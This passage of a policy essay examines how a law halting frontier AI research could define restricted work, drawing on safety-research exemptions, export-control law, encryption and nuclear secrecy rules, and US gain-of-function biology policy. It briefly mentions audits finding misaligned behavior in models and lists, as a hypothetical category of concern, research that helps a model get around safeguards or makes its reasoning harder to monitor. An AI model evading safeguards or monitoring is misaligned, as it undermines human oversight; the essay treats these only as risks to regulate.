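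The study covers models from early 2024 and before, so the exact correlations are out of date. Developers now routinely report GPQA scores as evidence of scientific ability, which supports at least one of the study's judgments. The study compares different models, but a regulator deciding on an exemption has to judge what a safety method does to one model. A technique could raise TruthfulQA scores without making the model better at anything else, even though larger models also do well on TruthfulQA. Testing the same model before and after applying the technique would show its effect directly. Ren and colleagues say that researchers often ignore norms of this kind, but a law could make the comparison compulsory.

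### A funding agency's wording

The U.S. National Science Foundation (NSF) drew a similar boundary when it offered $20 million for safety research in partnership with the funder Open Philanthropy. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) excludes proposals that don't focus on safety, as well as those that would make a system safer mainly as a "downstream effect" of better scores on ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy on standard tasks.

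*$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a forum announcement, took this wording to rule out research with high capability externalities. A reader replied that the wording is narrower. In the reader's view, it excludes work that makes a system safer only by making it more competent, but doesn't clearly exclude a tool for understanding models that turns out to help capability more than safety.

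The reader seems to be right, and InstructGPT is a good test. Its gains in truthfulness didn't come from higher accuracy on standard tasks, where it sometimes got worse, so the proposal would probably have been eligible. The wording would work better against a company that described a larger pre-training run as alignment work. The company could cite the audits Kaplan reported in 2026, which found slightly less misaligned behavior in Anthropic's models with stronger pre-training. But the clause would exclude that improvement because it would be a downstream effect of better general performance.

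The NSF call also excludes research on securing systems against adversaries. Read literally, this exclusion could rule out defenses against jailbreaks, one of the areas that *Safetywashing* found easiest to separate from capability. NSF may have had good administrative reasons for it, but a law that copied the call would fail to exempt some of the safety research least likely to advance capability.

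The more useful part of the NSF call may be its requirement that applicants state in plain English what safety meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would hold, and plan rigorous tests. One funded project, at Harvard, looks for mathematical assurances that AI systems will not stray from their intended behavior. An official can check a claim like that more easily than a researcher's general concern for safety. The stakes are higher under a law, however, because a researcher who misreads it could be prosecuted, while a rejected grant applicant can look for money elsewhere.

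### Interpretability, oversight and robustness

Interpretability, which Hendrycks calls transparency, looks like the easiest field to exempt because studying a model's internals doesn't change the model. Hendrycks and his coauthor wrote in 2022 that insights from the field had not helped anyone improve models. Christiano thought work that really explained what models do would be especially likely to help people improve them.

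Researchers at Anthropic, for example, had described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and continue it. That December, a group that included two researchers who had worked on FlashAttention turned this ability into a small test, found that a family of alternatives to the transformer failed it, and built a new design, H3, that passed. H3 came close to a transformer at predicting web text. No measurement of side effects would have flagged the Anthropic research, because it made no model more capable until other people read it and built on it.

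In scalable oversight, the same program can be both a safety tool and a capability tool. Suppose a team trains a model to find errors in mathematical proofs, so that people can supervise a system whose proofs they can't follow. Anyone can also have that system write 100 proofs and use the error-finder to choose the best. Davidson and colleagues' survey lists choosing among answers this way as one of the methods with large gains. The error-finder could also supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Ren and colleagues observe that people increasingly use the term "scalable oversight" for work that improves mathematical performance.

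Whether robustness research can be exempted depends on the type of attack. Scores on benchmarks of fixed, deliberately tricky questions mostly track capability, while resistance to jailbreaks does not. Training an image classifier on adversarial inputs usually makes it less accurate on ordinary pictures, so nobody would do it to advance capability. Hendrycks has said that if robustness research became the best way to raise accuracy, capability researchers would take it up and safety researchers should move to something else. Because a field's status could change in this way, a list of exempt fields would need regular revision.

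### An exemption by aim

The simplest exemption would cover research whose main purpose is to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Researchers know their own purposes, so they would know before starting a project whether it was exempt. The exemption would also protect work whose benefits are hard to measure, including most interpretability research.

It would also exempt nearly all the work in the dispute over human feedback, from the backflip experiment to InstructGPT. A participant in the discussion of Ngo's definitions proposed much the same test, defining alignment research as research with alignment as its main goal. Ngo replied that some people who train frontier models sincerely do so to study them for safety, so the test would count their training runs as alignment research. The test would also exclude a researcher who studies neural networks from curiosity, however useful the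 results.

If a halt exempted research aimed at safety, companies would have a strong reason to label every project they could as safety work. Anthropic had no such reason when it classed about 6% of its research compute as safety work, because no restrictions depended on the figure. Officials could ask for plans and internal messages as evidence of purpose. These might well show that a team sincerely cared about safety, but they would not show whether its work advanced capabilities.

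### An exemption by measured side effect

A law could instead exempt a project that improves a stated safety measure and raises capability by no more than a set amount. Testers would compare the model before and after the project, using the same compute per answer. The limit could be one point on an index like the one on which o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. This would exempt DeepSeek's language reward for R1, which made the model's reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced its coding performance. A frontier training run would not qualify, whatever its purpose.

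An effect test already permits research that doesn't raise capability, so the exemption adds nothing unless its limit on capability gains is above zero. The law then has to allow some capability in return for safety, and needs a rate of exchange between them. Christiano compares a project that adds 10 units of safety and 1 of capability with one that adds 1 of safety and no capability. If each unit of capability cancels X units of safety, the first project is worth 10 − X and the second is worth 1, so the first is better whenever X is below 9. A strict limit on side effects would permit only the second. Dean and Larsen's scheme for classifying compute would likewise count the first as capabilities work.

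This exemption has the usual weaknesses of an effect test, including that nobody can apply it until the work is done. It also has its own loophole, because a team could combine a training method that adds five points with a filter that takes five away, and report no net effect. Anyone who read the paper could then use the method without the filter. To close this loophole, testers would have to measure each component separately.

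The table compares what the two exemptions would let through.

| Project | Exempt by aim | Exempt by side effect |
|---|---|---|
| The 2017 experiments with games and robots | Yes | Probably, since they involved no general-purpose model |
| InstructGPT | Yes | Depends on whether the index includes people's preferences |
| Training a frontier model in order to study it | Yes | No |
| Studying neural networks out of curiosity | No | Only if it improves a safety measure |
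| A model that finds errors in proofs | Yes | Not if testers use it to choose among answers |
| Training image classifiers to resist attacks | Yes | Yes |

A law could combine the two by letting a team start based on its aim, then requiring it to stop and report if capability rose past the limit. That would at least protect researchers who started in good faith. Reviewers would then decide whether the safety benefit justified continuing, and they might often disagree, as the safety researchers in *TASTE* did.

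Much safety research could avoid that review if the law exempted studies that leave a model's weights unchanged and don't try to improve its answers. The exemption would cover most interpretability and anomaly detection research, as well as tests for dangerous behavior, and researchers could tell in advance that it applied to them. But it would also allow discoveries like induction heads, which others could use to design better networks. Alignment methods that retrain a model, including learning from human feedback, would need approval.

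## What export-control law shows about defining technology and basic research

U.S. export law already exempts some research from control, based on whether the researchers are free to publish it, whatever their aims. The rest of the law is also a useful precedent, because officials have used it for decades to determine which technical knowledge is controlled.

Export rules restrict less than a halt would because they apply to the transfer of knowledge, so an American company needs no license to invent something at home. But under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled information to a foreign employee in California generally counts as exporting it to that employee's country.

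### Information that makes the difference

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the underlying statute defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of a product, software or other technology, while BIS's regulations use the word "required".

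The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2017) defines "required" technology much more narrowly, as only the part "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". A physics textbook may be necessary for designing a fast chip, but it doesn't meet this definition because it is just as necessary for designing a slow one.

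The regulations illustrate this with an invented product that needs a license if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. With methods A, B and C, a manufacturer can reach 399 megahertz at most. If it adds methods D and E, it can reach 400. Therefore, only D and E are required technology.

U.S. export-control law already applies this effect test to AI hardware. The control list includes chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, calculated as speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operations. An H100 is rated at about 15,800. The list also covers the technology required to develop or produce such chips.

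Because the threshold applies to the finished product, a company can't avoid it by splitting a large gain into small ones. Suppose a list controlled any AI model that scored 180 or more on the capability index on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. A company's usual methods produce a model that scores 178, and a new optimizer and a new data filter add one point each. Neither addition looks important, but both are required because the model reaches 180 only with both.

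It is harder to say why the usual methods are not required as well. If one of them also adds a point, leaving it out would keep the model at 179, so it is just as responsible for the result. In 2015 BIS tried to settle such questions by defining "peculiarly responsible" in its proposed version of *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*. The definition would have counted all information used to make a controlled item, with exceptions such as information that manufacturers already used in uncontrolled products. That exception makes sense for machine parts, but it might well have exempted the transformer, which ordinary translation programs used years before anyone built a frontier model. BIS left the definition out of the final rule a year later.

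### Free because it is public

The research exemption is in section 734.8 of the regulations, BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. Results of fundamental research that are "intended to be published" are not subject to the regulations. Despite its name, fundamental research can include applied research. The research must be in science, engineering or mathematics, its results must be of a kind that people ordinarily publish and share widely, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

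The idea comes from a dispute in the early 1980s, when officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson found that little of the damaging leakage came from universities. It recommended restricting university research only if the field was moving quickly from basic science to application, the military uses were direct, the Soviet Union would benefit soon, and the United States was the only source or the other sources were equally secure.

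In 1985, President Reagan's directive NSDD-189 made openness the default for federally funded fundamental research. *Contract Accord 7*, UIDP's guide to research contracts between universities and companies, quotes the directive as saying that where national security requires control, the mechanism "is classification". Officials could classify a project, but they weren't supposed to put vaguer restrictions on work they had left unclassified.

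A project can lose the exemption without anyone classifying it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) tells its researchers that they lose it if they accept limits on the citizenship of the team or let a sponsor approve their publications. The exemption covers only the results of the research, so controlled software that a company lends to a university for an experiment stays controlled.

Suppose a team at an AI company develops a new optimizer and plans to publish it. The table shows how the rules would treat the optimizer as the company's plans change.

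| What happens | Treatment under export rules |
|---|---|
| The team is free to publish and intends to | Not subject to the rules |
| A journal rejects the paper | Still not subject to the rules |
| The company delays the paper briefly to file a patent | Still not subject to the rules |
| The company publishes the method but keeps the best settings secret | Only the settings are subject to the rules |
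| The company decides to keep everything secret | The optimizer is subject to the rules |

The second row follows BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, which count research intended for publication as fundamental research even if no journal accepts it. The team could also send the manuscript to a coauthor or reviewer in Beijing without a license. The size of the gain doesn't affect any row. If the optimizer cut the cost of training a hundredfold, the company could still publish it without a license, although it might need one to show the secret settings to a foreign engineer.

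This makes sense in a law meant to preserve an advantage over other countries, because a published method no longer gives one. A halt needs the opposite approach, because publication lets everyone with enough compute use a method that would otherwise help only one company.

### Weights instead of algorithms

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to GAO, the congressional audit agency, the rule required licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced AI models. It set the threshold for weights at 10^26 training operations and applied only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. According to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, even a closed model above the threshold was exempt if it was less powerful than the best open model. The release of a stronger open model could therefore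 exempt more closed models.

The rule covered weights but not the methods that produce them, probably because weights are easier to define and more immediately useful to a thief. Weights are a particular file, and their owner knows roughly how much compute went into training them. Anyone who steals them gets the model's abilities without paying for training. Someone who steals an algorithm still needs many chips to use it, and the rule restricted chips separately. Researchers had also published many of the important algorithms, so an entry for algorithms would have covered only those still secret.

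Adding "technology required for such models" to the list would not have filled this gap, because the rule measured models by compute. An optimizer that halves the compute needed for a given capability lets an equally capable model stay below the threshold of 10^26 operations, so it isn't responsible for taking a model past it. The "required" test would instead have covered software like ZeRO, which makes very large training runs possible. A halt that used this test would have to define its performance level by capability.

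The control on weights never took practical effect. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports. The entry for weights stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

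The November rule returns to controlling compute. Exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s. The U.S. list no longer has an entry for model weights and has none for training methods. A secret training method falls into a residual category, which requires a license mainly for embargoed countries, blacklisted buyers and certain military uses.

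Between these two decisions, the Commerce Department briefly controlled two models without defining a category for them. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented. The department withdrew the order on June 30 in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

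The order fit the definition of technology poorly. Technology is information for developing, producing or using some item, and Mayer Brown points out that the order never identified the item. The regulatory definition does mention "models", but that word has been there since at least 1996 and appears in a list with blueprints and diagrams. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes BIS's position since 2009 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no code or controlled technology. The order departed from that position. At a company with many foreign researchers, an order like this could stop research that a definition of restricted research would not cover.

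### China's draft list

China's export-control catalogue has a list of technologies that may not be exported and a much longer list of those whose export is restricted. In 2020, while the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China restricted a kind of algorithm defined by its function, recommending content based on data analysis. This gave Beijing a say in the sale.

On October 16, 2026, the Chinese government published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its export controls, 23 of them in AI. The table lists four of the AI entries, as described in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) and *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026).

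| Draft entry | Proposed treatment | Basis of the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data | Prohibited | Training data |
| AI agents that serve national defense, core government affairs or key information infrastructure | Prohibited | Use |
| Models with 2 trillion parameters (weights) or more | May be restricted | Size |
| Models with certain world-leading capabilities | May be restricted | Effect |

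Developers know a model's size before they train it, so they can tell in advance whether the third entry covers it. Chan names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models above the size threshold. But size is a poor measure of capability, and it becomes less reliable as methods improve. If a company learned to get the same performance from 1.5 trillion weights, its new model would fall below the threshold, and a small model distilled from Kimi K3 would fall far below it. The capability entry might still cover these models, although a model can stop being world-leading as soon as a competitor releases a better one.

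China's proposed AI export controls would have broad exemptions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would not apply to technology already public through papers or open-source releases, or to access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. GRPO and the DeepSeek-R1 weights would be exempt because DeepSeek has published them.

The Chinese draft's "already public" is narrower than the American "intended to be published". The draft would simplify licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a company might need permission to release a restricted model for the first time, even though anyone could pass it on afterward. If the final rules work that way, China would restrict publication in a way that U.S. law does not. Public consultation closed on November 15. Until final rules take effect, exporters must register certain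 transfers.

### Encryption: a clear definition that stopped working

For most of the 1990s, the U.S. government tried to control cryptography, a branch of computer science that companies and private individuals were developing on ordinary computers. Until the end of 1996, its munitions list included most encryption software, alongside tanks and missiles.

The definition was easy to apply, but it produced strange results. In 1994 the State Department decided that anyone could export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which included pages of printed source code. When the engineer Phil Karn asked about a disk with the same code, the department ruled that the disk was a munition. The distinction had some practical basis, since a disk saved the buyer from typing in the code, but it couldn't keep the knowledge in the country.

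The mathematician Daniel Bernstein exposed a different weakness in the rules, which restricted encryption but not hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a short fingerprint. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Bernstein wrote a program called Snuffle that turned a hash function into an encryption system. Like the radar engineer's approximation, the hash function belonged to a permitted topic, but a few lines of code were enough to use it for a restricted purpose.

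Officials also used a numerical threshold, readily allowing the export of some software with keys of up to 40 bits. Netscape therefore sold a browser with weaker encryption abroad than in the United States. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher broke a Netscape message in eight days by trying possible keys, mostly on idle workstations. In 1997 a Berkeley student broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Faster computers had made the exportable encryption easier to break, although the threshold had stayed the same.

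Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel held that requiring a license to publish encryption source code violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules in January 2000, before a final judgment. Another appeals court held that year that source code is protected speech. By then, strong foreign encryption products were easy to buy and American companies were complaining of lost sales.

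One part of the old system survives in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018). Published encryption software remains subject to export rules unless its source code meets certain conditions, which at that time meant notifying the government. Export law can therefore make an exception to the freedom to publish for one named subject, although this exception now requires little more than an email.

### Nuclear data: secret from the start

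Export law leaves unpublished information in its mildest category until the government lists it, whereas the Atomic Energy Act restricts information on the nuclear subjects it names from the start. Under this "born secret" doctrine, the information, called Restricted Data, is secret until the government releases it.

This rule can cover private inventions. In 2001 the Department of Energy classified parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that Silex, an Australian company, had developed without government money. The ordinary executive order on classification could not have covered that work, because it applies only to information the government owns, produces or controls.

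The definition has lasted for 80 years, partly because officials kept narrowing what it covers. They released most of the science of civilian reactors in the 1950s, when they wanted companies to build power plants. It also helped that the government paid for most nuclear research and that nobody could test a bomb design without scarce, closely guarded material.

The rule was weakest against outsiders who worked from public information. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from public sources and interviews. Morland had no security clearance, but the government got an injunction on the ground that the article contained Restricted Data. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter with much the same information. No higher court ever decided whether the government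 can classify what a private citizen works out independently.

### What would carry over to AI research

AI research today looks much more like encryption in the 1990s than like nuclear physics. Companies fund most of it themselves, the product is code, and foreign competitors also publish good work. All 36 innovations in Barnett's study appeared in papers, so the exemption for published research could have covered all of them, including the transformer.

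A halt could not keep that exemption in its present form. Classification, the remedy in NSDD-189, would rarely help, because a company's optimizer is not government information. A legislature would have to extend something like the nuclear rule to private AI research, or require permission to publish, as the encryption rules did. Either would invite a First Amendment challenge, and Bernstein's case suggests that the challenge might succeed. The government's best answer might be that AI now meets some of the Corson panel's conditions for restricting research, such as a short time from basic science to application. Only a year passed between the transformer paper and the first GPT model.

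A harder condition to meet is that the United States be the only source, or that other sources be equally secure. Encryption controls failed partly because buyers could get the same thing elsewhere. An international agreement would ease this problem if the main AI powers all joined and used the same definition. The American and Chinese approaches currently differ even on whether to list models.

AI compute is roughly like fissionable material in that it is scarce and officials can count it. That similarity supports limits on chips and large training runs, as in the November 2026 rule. It gives less support to limits on ideas, because a physicist needs enriched uranium to test a bomb design, while the inventors of the transformer needed eight ordinary chips to test theirs.

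The "required" test seems the part most worth borrowing. Drafters could set a capability level that no model may pass and require permission to publish a method only if it makes the difference between staying below that level and passing it. Researchers could then publish a clear improvement for small models without permission, but would need it for several small improvements that together took a model past the level. But the 400-megahertz example works because a manufacturer can build the product with and without methods D and E and measure its speed. Under a halt, nobody could lawfully build the model that would show which methods were required.

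## What dual-use biology rules show about defining dangerous experiments

Biologists have the same difficulty with measurement, because the only sure way to learn whether an experiment makes a virus more contagious is to make the virus. U.S. rules therefore require researchers to judge an experiment beforehand by what it is likely to produce. The rules concern "dual-use" research, which has a legitimate purpose but whose results could also do harm. Until 2025, the main rules applied only if an experiment used a listed pathogen or toxin, such as the Ebola virus, and was expected to have a certain effect, such as easier spread.

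### Seven kinds of experiment

The effects come from the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004). The council, an arm of the National Academies, had asked a committee to consider how terrorists might misuse biology. In one of the committee's cases, researchers in Australia tried to make a mousepox virus that would leave mice infertile, but the virus they produced killed many vaccinated mice.

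The committee proposed that experts review any experiment that would:

1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective
2. make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
3. make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
4. make a pathogen spread more easily
5. change which species it infects
6. help it escape diagnosis or detection
7. help someone turn a microbe or toxin into a weapon

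No entry names a technique. CRISPR gene editing arrived eight years later, and the list would have covered its use without amendment.

However, the committee did not mean the list as a legal definition. In the National Academies report, it preferred self-governance by scientists to rules that define inappropriate research, because weighing risks against benefits takes expert judgment in each case. It also noted that most experiments on dangerous microbes aim to find out what makes them dangerous, so the seven effects are part of the field's ordinary work. In the committee's view, the line between legitimate and prohibited research could not be drawn "a priori, stated in categorical terms, nor confirmed by remote observation".

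### Bird flu and the list of 15 agents

The government wrote a definition anyway, during a dispute over bird flu. The H5N1 strain has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passes from one person to another. In 2011 two research groups announced that they had made versions that could spread between mammals. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* describes a virus that passed between ferrets through the air and the year-long halt to H5N1 research that followed. Supporters wanted to know which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared an accident, or that someone would use the papers to make the virus. A federal advisory board first recommended leaving out key details, then changed its mind in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full.

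The U.S. Government issued its *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) that same month. The policy covered only research that involved one of 15 listed agents and that "produces, aims to produce, or is reasonably anticipated to produce" one of seven effects. The agents included highly pathogenic bird flu, Ebola and the anthrax bacterium. The effects resembled those of 2004, except that re-creating an extinct agent replaced weaponization. Officials then had to decide whether anyone could directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat. Patterson (2012), in *Dual Use Research of Concern*, used H5N1 as the case study when presenting the policy to university representatives.

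Most biologists only had to check whether the organism they studied was on the list of agents. A laboratory that studied yeast had nothing to report, whatever experiments it ran. But the list also left out SARS and MERS, two coronaviruses that can kill people. In 2014 the government separately paused funding for work that would make influenza, SARS or MERS more harmful, or help them spread among mammals through respiratory droplets. This was "gain-of-function" research, a term that can refer to any genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

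A 2017 framework replaced the three names with a class, potential pandemic pathogens, which soon led to a dispute over what it covered. Researchers in Wuhan, working partly with American funding, had put spike proteins from newly found bat coronaviruses onto a related bat virus. Mice infected with one of the new versions became sicker than those infected with the original. In 2021 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) told Congress that this result was unexpected, and that the framework had not applied because nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect people. Critics replied that the experiment was plainly gain-of-function research. It did fit the ordinary meaning of that term, but it could still fall outside the official definition.

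### What experts would expect

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged these rules into two categories. Category 1 covered research that involved an agent on a much longer list, might produce any of nine effects, and was judged open to misuse. Category 2 covered research on pathogens with pandemic potential, including any that researchers would probably create by modifying a milder one. It listed four effects, such as easier spread among humans, and required stricter review.

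Both categories depended on what was "reasonably anticipated". The policy defined this as an outcome that people with relevant expertise would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood", excluding outcomes they would consider possible but highly unlikely. This standard is more useful than the "would" and "might" in the draft AI treaty and its notes because it specifies whose expectation counts, but it doesn't settle whether a 5% chance is trivial.

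Suppose a virologist wants to pass H5N1 from ferret to ferret to see whether it begins to spread through the air. Under the 2024 policy, the proposal would go through these steps:

1. The virologist checks the object. Highly pathogenic bird flu is a listed agent, so the first condition is met.
2. The virologist considers the effect. Two groups have already succeeded, so experts would expect airborne spread with a non-trivial likelihood. Ferrets stand in for humans in flu research, which puts the experiment in Category 2.
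3. The virologist notes this in the funding proposal.
4. If the funding agency likes the science, a review board at the virologist's university checks the classification, weighs risks and benefits, and drafts a safety plan.
5. A government panel reviews the board's work. The experiment can't begin until the agency approves the plan and decides that the benefits justify the risks.

If the virologist only wanted to test an existing drug on seasonal flu, the proposal would normally fall outside Category 2. Texas Tech University tells its researchers that such work is exempt unless they should expect it to produce drug-resistant strains with enhanced pandemic potential.

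Step 2 is easy because the experiment repeats earlier work. Before 2011, some virologists doubted that H5N1 could adapt to spread this way, so the standard was hardest to apply to the first experiment, where it mattered most.

The policy was fairly well received, even by people who disagreed about the research. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter controls, gave it an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was "a lot clearer and more specific" than earlier guidance.

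### Keeping the effects and dropping the agents

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but President Trump ordered its replacement the day before. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) defines dangerous gain-of-function research by seven outcomes, which match the seven effects of 2012 almost word for word. The order drops the list of agents and covers research on any infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease, if the research could have "significant societal consequences" and seeks or achieves one of the outcomes.

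OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces NIH's account of how its infectious disease institute identified projects to pause. Staff listed the projects that might fit the definition, then removed those they judged did not. NIH's principal deputy director called the removals inappropriate and had them submit the full list. NIH defended using the full list by saying that the pause was temporary and that a final decision on each project would come later.

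The pause covered 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. It was not among the 15 agents listed in the 2012 policy, and the 2024 policy expressly excluded it from Category 1. Some of the paused work involved antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen.

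Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis and HIV research, objected that the suspended awards had passed peer review and complied with existing safety rules, and that studying a pathogen does not always mean making it stronger. In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology wrote to NIH's director on behalf of 40 organizations to protest the suspension of dozens of grants. These groups represent people who lost funding, but the tuberculosis projects support their complaint. The list of outcomes had hardly changed since 2012, so much of the increase in coverage must have come from dropping the list of agents.

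### The policy of July 2026

The order gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, and they took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, and describes the change as a shift from using lists to assessing risk. It bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. Research that "could potentially" have such an outcome may receive funding only after an independent body confirms that it doesn't meet the stricter definition.

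The investigator still judges the research first, now in a signed statement, and a university board of at least five experts still reviews the risky cases. But the penalties are heavier. An investigator who fails to recognize and report an unanticipated dangerous result can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

On its page *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the federal health preparedness office, ASPR, defends the change by contrasting a "single, clear standard" with the "complex and subjective" policies of the past. A good argument for dropping the list is that drafters can't name a virus that nobody has made yet. The new policy covers mirror organisms, for instance, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

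But the standard isn't clear. The policy defines "has the potential" in nearly the same words that the 2024 policy used for "reasonably anticipated", but it doesn't define "substantial risk" or "could potentially", which its two central definitions depend on. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch, who had praised the clarity of the 2024 policy, as saying that the ways officials might apply this one "range from too permissive to too restrictive". ASM also objected to the breadth of the categories.

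Agencies had until October 18 to set up the independent body and until November 17 to publish guidance. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the projects paused in 2025 stay paused until both exist. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their boards.

The US Government Accountability Office's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) concluded that the 2017 framework did not make clear how the health department reviewed research proposals, and that other gaps might let risky research escape oversight. The office recommended standard terms for identifying risky proposals, but the department had not adopted them by December 2025.

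GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that people still disagreed about the terms and gives its own definition. That definition includes research that removes a trait from a microbe, which biologists would normally call loss of function, if this could make the microbe more harmful to people.

### An AI version of the test

In 2023 Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis proposed adapting the biology criteria to research on large language models. A halt could use the same structure. Suppose a law restricted any research involving a general-purpose AI model if experts would reasonably anticipate that the research would have one of six effects. The effects in the table are invented, adapted from the ones in biology.

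| Effect in biology | Invented counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| Makes an agent more harmful | Gives more capability from the same compute |
| Helps it spread | Lets people train or run a model on fewer chips, or on unmonitored ones |
| Helps it escape detection | Makes a model's reasoning, or a training run, harder to monitor |
| Makes it resist drugs | Helps a model get around safeguards |
| Lets it infect new species | Carries a skill from a narrow system into general-purpose models |
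| Re-creates an extinct agent | Rebuilds a withdrawn model, for example by distillation |

The analogy holds here. The first row would cover better data filters and reinforcement learning algorithms, and the second would cover ZeRO and many faster kernels, although none of these are on the list.

The 2017 transformer paper is a harder test because it was about a translation program. Nobody had yet built a general-purpose language model, so the paper would not have met the first condition, much as the bat viruses did not. Drafters could extend that condition to any neural network trained on text, but the law would then cover every other translation paper from that year that was expected to produce a gain, as well as the transformer paper.

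The effect in the first row is easier to establish, at least afterward, because the paper's English–German figures show a large saving in compute. Experts might not have anticipated that saving, though, given Shazeer's estimate that even a brilliant researcher's surest idea has about a 2% chance of working. Before anyone had tested it, almost every new design would meet the standard if 2% counts as non-trivial, and almost none would if 2% counts as highly unlikely.

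Reviewers would also have had to decide whether the results could pose a significant threat. None of the conference's own reviewers considered anything beyond language processing, so a safety board would probably have cleared the paper.

A paper that proposed a successor to the transformer today would come closer to meeting the criteria for object and threat, because people now know what large language models can do. Its first experiments might use only a tiny model, but drafters could borrow the wording of Category 2, which covers milder pathogens that researchers expect to turn into dangerous ones. The 2% problem would remain.

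### Where the analogy fails

AI has no equivalent of biology's list of agents. Anthrax is a physical thing with a name, and a biologist knows whether it is in the freezer. The nearest equivalent in AI is a particular model's weights, but a researcher can invent a training method without having any listed model. The list was the main reason biology's rules spared harmless research, as became clear with the tuberculosis projects once the list was gone. An AI rule would start without a list, which is the position biology reached in 2025.

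The effects also distinguish dangerous work from ordinary work less well in AI than in biology. Making a vaccine fail is harmful in itself, and a researcher needs a special reason to do it. Much machine learning research, including work on translation and medical scans, aims to get more capability from the same compute. The AI test would therefore depend mostly on the judgment about serious consequences, which is the vaguest part of the biology rules.

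A training method is also far easier to copy than a biology experiment. Someone who wants to repeat the ferret experiment needs the virus, the animals and a high-containment laboratory. Most of the safeguards in the biology policies rely on these physical requirements, for example by restricting access to the laboratory or changing the experiment so that it can't produce the dangerous strain. A training method is only information, so once a team knows that the method works, secrecy is the main safeguard left.

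The 2026 policy distinguishes information from physical work. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless countries or organizations of concern are involved. The restrictions begin when someone plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will also monitor how AI and biology interact. AI research has no similar step from computation to laboratory work. The closest equivalent is moving from a small run to a large one, which a compute ceiling already covers.

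The biology rules also work mainly through federal grants. According to a footnote in the 2026 policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would take a new statute. Companies pay for most frontier AI research, so halting it would require a statute from the start, possibly one with prison sentences. "Non-trivial likelihood" may be a good enough standard for deciding which grant proposals need a second look, which is close to what the 2004 committee wanted from its seven experiments, but it would be much harder to defend in a criminal trial.
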